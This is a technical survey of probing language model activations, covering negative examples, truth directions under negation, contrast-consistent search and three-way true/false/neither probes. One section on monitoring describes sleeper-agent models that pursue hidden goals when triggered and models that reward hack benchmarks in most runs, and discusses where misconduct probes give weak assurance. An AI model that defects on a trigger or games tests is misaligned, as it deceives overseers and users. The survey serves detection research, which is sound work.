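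To represent denials, we add a third number that records whether the sentence contains "not". If kind sentences average (2, 1, 0) and denials average (−1, 1, 1), the probe's direction is the difference, (3, 0, −1). "The train leaves at noon" then scores 0 and "The train does not leave at noon" scores −1, although neither is about kindness. Adding sentences such as "What she did was not cruel" to the positive examples would make the probe rely less on the word "not".

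The first two probes together give more information than either alone. Subtracting half of the first score from the second leaves only the topic number, because (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). Suppose the activation of a sentence with one kind and one cruel act were the sum of the two averages, (2, 1) + (−2, 1) = (0, 2). The first probe would score it 0, the same as the timetable, but its topic number would be 2, while the timetable's is 0. In this toy model, the first score tracks the balance of evidence and the topic number tracks the total. Experiments would have to show whether real activations add this way.

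The choice of negatives also affects steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and see how the output changes. Subtracting (4, 0) pushes a kind sentence towards cruelty, while subtracting (2, 1) moves it to the position of unrelated text.

### Negatives that leave the concept out

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used unrelated text as negative examples in *What are They Thinking?* because they wanted probes that detect whether a concept is present or absent. They built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

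Unrelated text often differs from the positives in length, grammar and style, and a probe can exploit any of these differences. To prevent this, the researchers used passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote two new passages with the same sentence structure, one showing the concept and one not. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" in the positive passage, and Sarah posts, "I need the followers to see this" in the negative one.

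The prompt for the negative examples specified text irrelevant to the concept, "not even showing the opposite of this", so a low score from these probes is meant to indicate that the concept is absent, not that the text opposes it. For ambition, the prompt for the positive examples also excluded passages about a lack of ambition. This avoids the problem with the "care/harm" label in Reblitz-Richardson's data, which put both sides of a concept in the positive class.

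A later step was less strict. The researchers had GPT-4o relabel every passage, but this time they asked only whether the passage implied the concept. GPT-4o labelled everything else 0, including any opposites that had slipped in. In one of the published negatives for envy, the narrator admires a woman's profile picture and leaves a heartfelt comment, which is closer to the opposite of envy than to an unrelated subject. The new labels matched human labels 92–98% of the time, depending on the concept, but the human labels also recorded only whether the concept was present. The researchers kept only pairs whose two passages received different labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept.

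They trained probes on seven open models. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, ambition probes that used the last token of each passage were 91% accurate at layer 15 and 92% at the final layer. A probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer reached 87%. At that point each vector depends only on the token itself, so word choice was enough to separate most of the passages. Matching the grammar had left vocabulary as a cue, which is hard to avoid when the negatives must be irrelevant to the concept.

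This makes it uncertain how such a probe would score "She had no interest in promotion, titles or prizes", which describes a lack of ambition in words that ambitious passages often contain. High accuracy on the test passages doesn't show how the probe would score this sentence, because those passages came from the same procedure as the training passages.

The researchers also ran the probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two linking sentences showed the concept. Averaged over 50 stories, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards, which is good evidence that the probe follows the presence of ambition through a longer text. But the output fell because the later sentences were about something else, not because a character had given up an ambition.

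### What happens when "not true" changes

The worked example changed the negatives and recalculated the direction. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies and colleagues (2025) did something similar with truth probes on real models. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, then moved some of the other examples into the true class and retrained it. The activations stayed the same, so any change in the probe came from the labels.

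The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered sixteen open models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the definitions of words. The statements followed templates such as "The city of [city] is located in [country]", in both affirmative and negated forms. Besides true and false statements, there were several kinds of material that were neither:

- **Synthetic statements** used invented names that the researchers had checked against databases and the web. A model has presumably never seen these names and has no basis for a verdict.
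- **Fictional statements** were about things from stories, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas". A model may well recognise them, but they have no truth value in the real world.
- **Noise** consisted of random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations, and served as a control.

At first, the researchers labelled all of these "not true", along with the false statements. A low score could therefore mean that a statement was false, was about a fictional place, or contained a name that wasn't in the model's training data. The researchers then relabelled one kind at a time as true. The table shows the share of the probes' predictions that flipped as a result.

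| Relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.3% | about 9% |
| Noise | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Synthetic statements caused the most flips in every subject, though for cities the figure isn't far above the 2.8% from relabelling random vectors. For word definitions, 3,233 of the old probes' 6,915 predictions of "true", or about 47%, changed to "not true" with the new probes, even though the researchers had widened the definition of truth.

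The later version of the study, with 21 models, reports much smaller effects. After retraining, a probe almost always rejected less than 10% of the true statements it had accepted before. For drugs and words, synthetic statements still often caused more rejections than fictional ones, so that ordering is better supported than the 47% figure.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, arguing that models have stable representations of fictional places they have read about but not of names they have never seen. A simpler explanation, the distances between the groups, may also contribute. The study measured these with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. For cities, false statements were 0.40 from the true ones, synthetic statements 0.58 and fictional ones 2.28. A probe can raise the score of a distant group by adding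 a small weight along the line towards it. An extra weight of 1 raises the score of a group 2 units away by 2 points, but the same gain for a group half a unit away takes an extra weight of 4. Relabelling a nearby group can therefore turn the probe's direction much further than relabelling a distant one, whatever the reason for the difference in distance.

How far the direction turned also bears on whether evidence for and against truth are separate signals. The original probe contrasted statements that the model had reason to accept with all the rest, so a low score meant a lack of support. Once synthetic statements counted as true, a low score came closer to meaning opposition, because most of the statements about which the model knew nothing had moved to the other side. (The fictional statements stayed among the negatives, so the contrast wasn't clean.)

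If a model placed all statements on one line, with false ones at −1, unknown ones at 0 and true ones at 1, the boundary would be at 0.5 for the first contrast and −0.5 for the second, but the direction would be the same. Dies and colleagues instead found that the direction rotated. For word definitions, the new direction was often nearly at right angles to the old one. Unknown statements were therefore not simply halfway between true and false. This rotation doesn't establish that support and opposition have separate directions, because a direction for familiar names would produce the same rotation. Researchers can avoid relabelling by training one probe for each of the three classes, as a later section describes.

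### Negatives for monitoring behaviour

Probes that monitor AI systems for misconduct raise the same problem, with higher stakes. A low score lets a system continue, so it matters whether the score indicates good behaviour or only that the system's behaviour does not resemble the known bad cases.

Anthropic used denials as negative examples in its "defection probes" for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger made them pursue a hidden goal. In each training pair, someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The probes predicted when the sleeper agents would defect with AUROC scores above 99%, even though the pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the agents' specific dangerous behaviour.

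When the probe was used, most low-scoring activations came from ordinary work in which nobody had asked about danger or denied it. The AUROC shows only that this work scored below defection. The ranking would be the same if denials scored far lower than ordinary work, so it can't establish that the two were similar.

Ordinary behaviour is also the easiest source of negatives to collect, because serious misconduct is rare in most data. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that, with one to ten positive examples, probes for spam and dishonesty worked better on average when trained on many negatives than on equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is a good reason to use plentiful ordinary text, but a low score from such a probe then means little more than that the input resembles ordinary text.

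For some kinds of misconduct, ordinary behaviour isn't a safe source of negatives. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes monitors for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire measured three capable open models on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Using a random sample of those runs as honest negatives would mislabel at least half of them. A dataset from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) addresses this problem. METR had people review transcripts of AI agents at work, and the dataset includes a large collection of runs confirmed as benign, for use as controls.

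Goodfire computed its direction as a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represented, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept and isn't an accident of the code examples.

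A high score also doesn't require the model to be cheating, since the passages only describe cheating. A low score suggests that the idea of gaming a test is absent from the activations. That could be because the model solved the task honestly, tried honestly and failed, or was doing something to which the idea doesn't apply. To separate cheating from talk about cheating, a probe would need negative examples that discuss reward hacking without doing it.

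A probe can get an excellent score from the wrong contrast. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested a direction that separates a fine-tuned version of a coding model from the original. The direction told the two models apart perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but did not reliably predict harmful actions. All the negative examples came from the original model, so a low score meant that an activation looked like the original model's, regardless of what either model was about to do.

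## Negated statements as a test of truth probes

Negation is an easy way to check what a truth probe has learned, because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and changes little else. A probe that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score "Paris is not in France" as false. Replacing France with the wrong country gives two more statements, and in that pair the negated one is true.

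| Statement | Truth | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | True | Yes |
| "Paris is in Japan." | False | No |
| "Paris is not in France." | False | Yes |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | True | No |

The first two statements affirm their content and the last two deny it, so they differ in polarity. In a training set of affirmative statements, truth and matching always coincide, so a probe may have learned either. Negated statements show which one it learned. A probe that tracks truth ranks true negated statements above false ones, with an AUROC near 1, while a probe that tracks matching ranks them in the reverse order, with an AUROC near 0. If the probe responds only to true statements without "not", it gives all negated statements similar low scores, and the AUROC is near 0.5.

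### Contrast-consistent search

An influential early method used the expected reversal in training rather than as a test. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels for which statements are true. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", so exactly one of the two is true.

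The activations of the two texts also differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from each "No" text. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, p_yes or p_no. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

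consistency = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]²

confidence = [the smaller of p_yes and p_no]²

The consistency term is zero only when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe trained on this term alone could return 0.5 for everything, which the confidence term penalises, while one trained only on the confidence term could return 0 for everything.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
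| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe of support would return the values in the third row if the model had no evidence for either answer, and those in the fourth if it had strong evidence for both. CCS penalises these two cases most, so it assumes complementarity from the start.

The same assumption affects which direction CCS looks for. The sigmoids of two scores add up to one only when the scores are opposite numbers, such as 2 and −2, so CCS looks for a direction that gives the two texts in each pair opposite scores. Suppose the model also represented how much evidence it had about cats, equally in both texts. Including that quantity would raise or lower both scores together, and they would no longer be opposites, so training pushes the probe to ignore it. If the outputs of a CCS probe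 add up to one, that is a result of its training and isn't evidence about whether the model stores support and opposition separately.

To get an answer from CCS, Burns and colleagues averaged p_yes and 1 − p_no. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they tried both and reported the higher accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic probes trained with labels. When the researchers tried to mislead the UnifiedQA model by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

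However, other properties besides truth could also satisfy the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treats "Yes" versus "No" as the most prominent difference between the two texts, and warns that the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge either.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied the negation test to ordinary labelled probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's well-known truth probe, a small neural network, on Meta's LLaMA 30b. In each test, they trained it on affirmative statements about several subjects and tested it on a subject it had not seen. It correctly classified 81–83% of affirmative statements about science but only 37–41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from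 72–77% to 43–56%.

A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18% on the negated science statements. Random guessing would score 50%. The actual accuracies fall between 18% and 50%, so the probe seems to have relied partly on the content being negated and partly on something that negation disrupted.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and the negated company statements to the training data. The training data now included every fact in the science test in its affirmative form, as well as 550 labelled negations, but the probe still classified only 53–60% of the negated science statements correctly. In the reverse experiment, it classified 57–63% of the negated company statements correctly.

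CCS failed differently. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the pair's shorter account, describes CCS probes trained on simple statements and their negations. The linear probes reached near-perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was 53–56%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because CCS takes the better of the two possible signs. At two of the three layers, the nonlinear probes had simply learned to detect which statement was negated, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues recommend.

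Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can't single out truth even in principle, because the probabilities of any property and its negation add up to one. This is also true of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed," for example. They also point out that the loss is lower for extreme probabilities, however unsure the model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. A CCS probability is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the model has, even when the probe classifies the statement correctly.

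Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a plausible cause of the failures of labelled probes. They considered the earlier statements confusing and wrote simpler ones, mostly from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false.

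Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may detect a feature such as "close association", which is high for Beijing and China whether or not the sentence contains "not". If so, training on affirmative and negated statements together should help, because a probe that relied on association would do well on the affirmative statements and badly on the negated ones. Their probes generalised better after such training, mainly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

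Probes trained on "x is larger than y" also improved when the researchers added "x is smaller than y" to the training data. Neither form contains a negation, so familiarity with the word "not" doesn't fully explain the benefit of training on negated statements. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text didn't reproduce the truth probes' results, and they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

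In LLaMA-2-13B, the angle between the false-to-true directions for affirmative and negated statements also changed across layers. The two directions were roughly opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers.

### Two directions from four groups

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain these results with two directions. The simplest way to calculate them starts from the average activation of each of four groups of statements: affirmative and true (AT), affirmative and false (AF), negated and true (NT), and negated and false (NF). These give one truth direction for each polarity:

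t_A = AT − AF

t_N = NT − NF

Adding and subtracting the two gives a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive one, t_P:

t_G = t_A + t_N

t_P = t_A − t_N

Only the directions of t_G and t_P matter here, so some authors rescale the vectors. True statements score higher than false ones along t_G, whether the statements are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

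Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first encodes whether the statement is true, the second whether the city and country match, and the third whether the sentence contains "not". The second number varies twice as much as the first. Then t_A = (2, 4, 0) and t_N = (2, −4, 0), so t_G = (4, 0, 0) and t_P = (0, 8, 0). The table shows each statement's score along three of these directions.

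| Statement | Activation | Along t_A | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." (AT) | (1, 2, 0) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| "Paris is in Japan." (AF) | (−1, −2, 0) | −10 | −4 | −16 |
| "Paris is not in Japan." (NT) | (1, −2, 1) | −6 | 4 | −16 |
| "Paris is not in France." (NF) | (−1, 2, 1) | 6 | −4 | 16 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_A. It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, even though the first number in the activations tracks truth perfectly. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the second number from the probe's direction, so the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

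The example also shows when a probe will invert. Along t_A, the score of the true negated statement minus that of the false one is −6 − 6 = −12. This is the product t_A·t_N, which also equals

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / 4 = (16 − 64) / 4 = −12

The probe inverts whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If matching were as strong as truth, with a value of 1 instead of 2, the two lengths would be equal and the probe would give both negated statements a score of 0. If matching were half as strong as truth, the product would be +3 and the probe would classify them correctly. So if the matching signal gradually weakened relative to truth, it would produce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, where the directions are first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned.

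Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by fitting this formula to real activations:

activation ≈ dataset average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The test covered six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and used directions fitted to the other five topics each time. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified most statements of both polarities correctly. t_P did well on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero, as in the table.

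Despite the name "polarity-sensitive", t_P records whether a claim would be true without the "not", rather than whether the sentence contains "not". In these datasets, that is the same as whether the city and country match, so the product τ·p is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Japan. The formula uses separate dataset averages for affirmative and negated statements, so the effect of the word "not" itself, the third number in the example, drops out. Bürger and colleagues estimated that effect separately, as a direction from negated to affirmative statements, and used it with t_G to build a lie detector.

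The detector was no better than logistic regression on new topics (93.9% against 94.5%), and both beat CCS (82.3%). It did better than logistic regression on less familiar material, correctly classifying 75% of statements containing "and" or "or", compared with 70%. In role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites, it separated the model's clear lies from its truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

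### The model and the layer both matter

If t_G and t_P vary in strength, a probe trained on affirmative statements could fail in one model and succeed in another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Llama models, using the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues. They trained four types of probe on each topic's affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones.

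| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made very little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that failures on negation come mainly from the model, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested that they come from the probing method. Probes that Bao and colleagues ran on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes had not created the truth signal themselves.

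They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. That layer isn't necessarily the one where affirmative and negated statements agree.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, but those in the middle layers did well.

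Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth each of the two directions accounted for.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction (t_P) | General truth direction (t_G) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger of the two |

As the worked example predicts, the probes invert where t_P is stronger and recover once t_G overtakes it. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model. Bao and colleagues tested both versions of Llama-3.1-8B at roughly the same layer, which may help explain why their probes transferred on only some topics. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions.

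They also describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, but matching, or association in Marks and Tegmark's sense, is a better description. Polarity can't be quite right, because a direction that captured only polarity would give every affirmative statement the same score, but these probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. An AUROC of 0 is a reversed signal, so the early layers already contain enough information to classify the negated statements.

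Even in the middle layers, the truth direction depends on the prompt. Probes trained on city statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them were almost at right angles to probes trained on the bare statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) added sentences that supported or contradicted the statement, some of them negated. The probes generally responded to this evidence, but context that should have made no difference often changed their scores too.

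The inversion doesn't always disappear by the middle of a model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applied the four-group design to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. At layer 14, halfway through the model, a direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. If t_A and t_N are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

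Vicidomini then recovered t_P without using labels for which statements contained "not". The data mixed affirmative and negated pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The method finds the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest overall. Swapping the two statements in a pair only reverses the sign of their difference, so it doesn't matter which one is true. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

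The same is true in the worked example, where the two differences, (2, 4, 0) and (2, −4, 0), are larger in the second number than in the first. A method that picks out the most prominent difference between true and false statements can therefore find matching instead of truth when the data include negation, much as critics of CCS had warned.

For this reason, Vicidomini built the main truth direction from pairs without "not", such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Adding "not" would have brought in the polarity signal and shifted the position of every later word. The method used the activation at the full stop that ended each sentence. Without the full stop, the last token would have been "star" or "planet", and the probe could have read that word instead of any judgement about the sentence.

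### Checking a statement against its opposite

CCS pushes the "Yes" and "No" probabilities for one statement to sum to one, but it doesn't directly compare a statement with its opposite. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) added this comparison in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses pairs of safe and harmful statements. Some pairs differ only by "not", while others are separately worded opposites, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

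A CCS probe gives each pair four probabilities: s_yes and s_no for the safe statement followed by "Yes" or "No", and h_yes and h_no for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s_yes should be close to h_no, and s_no close to h_yes. The first metric, Polar Consistency (PC), measures how far the probe departs from this:

PC = ½ [(s_yes − h_no)² + (s_no − h_yes)²] × sign(s_yes − h_yes) × sign(h_no − s_no)

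It is close to 0 when the probe treats the two statements as mirror images. The signs make it negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The second metric, the Contradiction Index (CI), is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s_yes·h_yes + s_no·h_no

The first three rows below come from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the fourth applies their formulas to a probe that always returns 0.5.

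| Case | s_yes | s_no | h_yes | h_no | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts safe, rejects harmful | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither metric is enough on its own. The probe with no clear preference has a lower Contradiction Index than the one that separates the statements well, because multiplying small probabilities gives a small product. The probe that always returns 0.5 has a perfect Polar Consistency of 0. The four original probabilities distinguish these cases.

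Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", which keeps an extra token in the same place but removes the negation. In the larger models, this replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between negated pairs and separately worded ones changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073.

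The "ttt" control removes both the word "not" and its meaning, so it can't show on its own whether the model processes the meaning or the probe merely detects the word. But about 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe that only detected the word would classify them barely better than chance. The metrics covered only models in which the probe reached at least 62.5% accuracy.

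The results were still far from ideal. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28% of layers reached an accuracy of 75%, and the median Contradiction Index at that level was 0.41. That is closer to the 0.50 scored by a probe that always returns 0.5 than to the 0.17 scored by the clean example. Some of these contradictions may come from the probe rather than the model, because CCS pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the signal is weak.

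### Why polarity is not falsity

A two-number probe needs a separate signal for evidence against a claim, and the second direction in these studies, t_P, does not provide one. A direction for falsity would have to give high scores to both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in France". In the worked example, one of these false statements scores −16 along t_P and the other scores 16. The two true statements also score −16 and 16, so this score alone does not show whether a statement is true.

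The directions t_A and t_N don't separate evidence for a statement from evidence against it either, because each is a signed scale with true statements at one end and false ones at the other. They differ in the kind of sentence they apply to, with t_A covering affirmative statements and t_N covering negated ones.

Numerical comparisons provide more direct evidence. Bürger and colleagues found that statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate by truth along t_G but not along t_P. If t_P represented falsity, it should separate the false comparisons from the true ones. The activations instead seem to represent these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated.

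The four-group design also couldn't have revealed a separate direction for falsity. Four averages have only three independent differences, which here are truth, polarity and the product of the two. Every statement is clearly true or clearly false, so evidence for it is high whenever evidence against it is low. The balance of evidence therefore changes between statements, but there is no reason to expect the total to change.

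A fifth group, such as the statements with invented names that Dies and colleagues used, could change this. Training separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" requires such a group.

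## Separate probes for true, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained three probes on each of 16 open models, for statements that are true, false and neither. Each probe has its own direction, so the training doesn't force evidence for a statement and evidence against it to be exact opposites. They think models probably have three separate concepts with distinct mechanisms, rather than one scale from false to true. The probes separate the three groups very well, but this supports separate mechanisms less strongly than it seems to.

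### Three labels from two thresholds

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write K for what a model has retained from its training, and define the labels by comparing two probabilities with a threshold ζ, which is above 0.5:

true: P(statement | K) ≥ ζ

false: P(negation | K) ≥ ζ

neither: both probabilities are below ζ

With ζ = 0.8, the definitions give these results:

| P(statement) | P(negation) | Label |
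|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | True |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | False |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | True and false |

In the top three rows the probabilities add up to one, so a single probability with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8 would produce the same three labels. The bottom two rows are possible only without complementarity, an assumption Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject. But a statement with strong evidence on both sides then meets the definitions of both "true" and "false", and the scheme has no label for it. The scheme therefore covers what Belnap and Dunn call gaps (neither true nor false) but not gluts (both true and false).

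Among the assumptions of earlier probes that they criticise, three shaped the design of their own:

- **Truth and falsehood are two ends of one scale.** They argue that this treats every statement not confirmed as true as if it were false. That goes too far, because a probability of 0.5 confirms neither a statement nor its negation. Their objection applies better to probes that must answer "true" or "false" every time.
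- **The model has retained every fact in the dataset.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned where Bissau is has no reason to represent it as false. Training a probe on that label would then introduce an error.
- **The last token carries the verdict.** Many probes use only the full stop at the end of "Boston is in the US.", although the claim is complete one token earlier.

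A binary probe might return 0.5 for several reasons. The model may know too little, or the probe may have had too little training. The sentence may be a request, such as "pass the salt", or a fragment like "Boston is in", which doesn't yet make a claim.

### How the three probes work

The method, sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning), builds on multiple-instance learning, which trains on groups of items, called bags, when only the group has a label. Here a bag contains the activations of all the tokens in one statement at one layer. For the is-true probe, true statements are positive bags, and statements that are false or neither are negative bags. A positive bag should contain at least one token that carries the signal, and a negative bag should contain none.

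Training starts with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It gives each token a score, θ·x + β, and pays a penalty whenever a score breaks one of two rules. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag of L tokens, one token might deserve +1 and the other L − 1 might deserve −1, so the average score should be at least

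[1 − (L − 1)] / L = (2 − L) / L

For a true statement of eight tokens, the required average is −0.75. The rule is lenient because most tokens in a true statement don't indicate whether it is true.

The next step ranks all the tokens in the positive bags by score. It labels a token positive if it falls in a fixed top fraction, η, and belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim. It labels all other tokens negative. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", "Latvia" can be positive but "Riga" can't, however high its score. An ordinary SVM then trains on the individual labeled tokens, and its weights are the final is-true direction.

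If no token in a true statement scores high enough, the whole statement becomes negative training data for the is-true probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe this step as excluding examples with little support in the model, but their algorithm keeps the tokens in the training set and reverses their label. Reversing the label makes sense if the model doesn't encode the fact, but if the first SVM missed a signal that was there, the second SVM is trained to make the same mistake.

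The same procedure produces the is-false and is-neither probes. To combine the three, a softmax rescales each probe's score to a value z and converts the values into probabilities:

p_true = e^(z_true) / (e^(z_true) + e^(z_false) + e^(z_neither))

The formulas for "false" and "neither" have the same denominator, so the three probabilities add up to one. The probes' initial outputs have no constraint on their sum, but this last step reintroduces one. The values below are invented to show the effect.

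| z_true | z_false | z_neither | p_true | p_false | p_neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the softmax output, so the output can't represent strong support together with strong opposition as, say, 0.9 and 0.9. It can still distinguish more cases than a binary probe can. A statement with evidence on both sides could get about 0.5 for "true" and 0.5 for "false", while one with no evidence could get nearly 1 for "neither". But the training data contain no statements with strong evidence on both sides, so there is no reason to expect the even split between "true" and "false". The three scores before the softmax are better for measuring support and opposition separately.

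### When the probe declines to answer

The softmax probabilities needn't match how often the probe is right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add conformal prediction, a method that uses a separate set of labelled examples, the calibration set, to decide which labels remain plausible for a new statement. It starts with a measure of how badly a label fits:

misfit = [1 − (p_label − largest other probability)] / 2

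Suppose the probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The misfit of "true" is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. For "false" it is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and for "neither" it is 0.8. The method keeps a label if more than 10% of the correct labels in the calibration set have a misfit at least as large, counting the new statement as one of the examples. If 30 of 99 calibration examples have a misfit of 0.25 or more, but only four reach 0.75, the method keeps "true" and rejects the other two labels. The probe answers when exactly one label is kept and abstains otherwise.

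If new statements resemble the calibration set, the surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all statements, so it doesn't guarantee that 90% of the probe's answers are right. For example, the probe might abstain on half of the statements because several labels survived. If the surviving labels always included the correct one in that half, all the errors would be in the other half, where up to 20% of the answers could be wrong.

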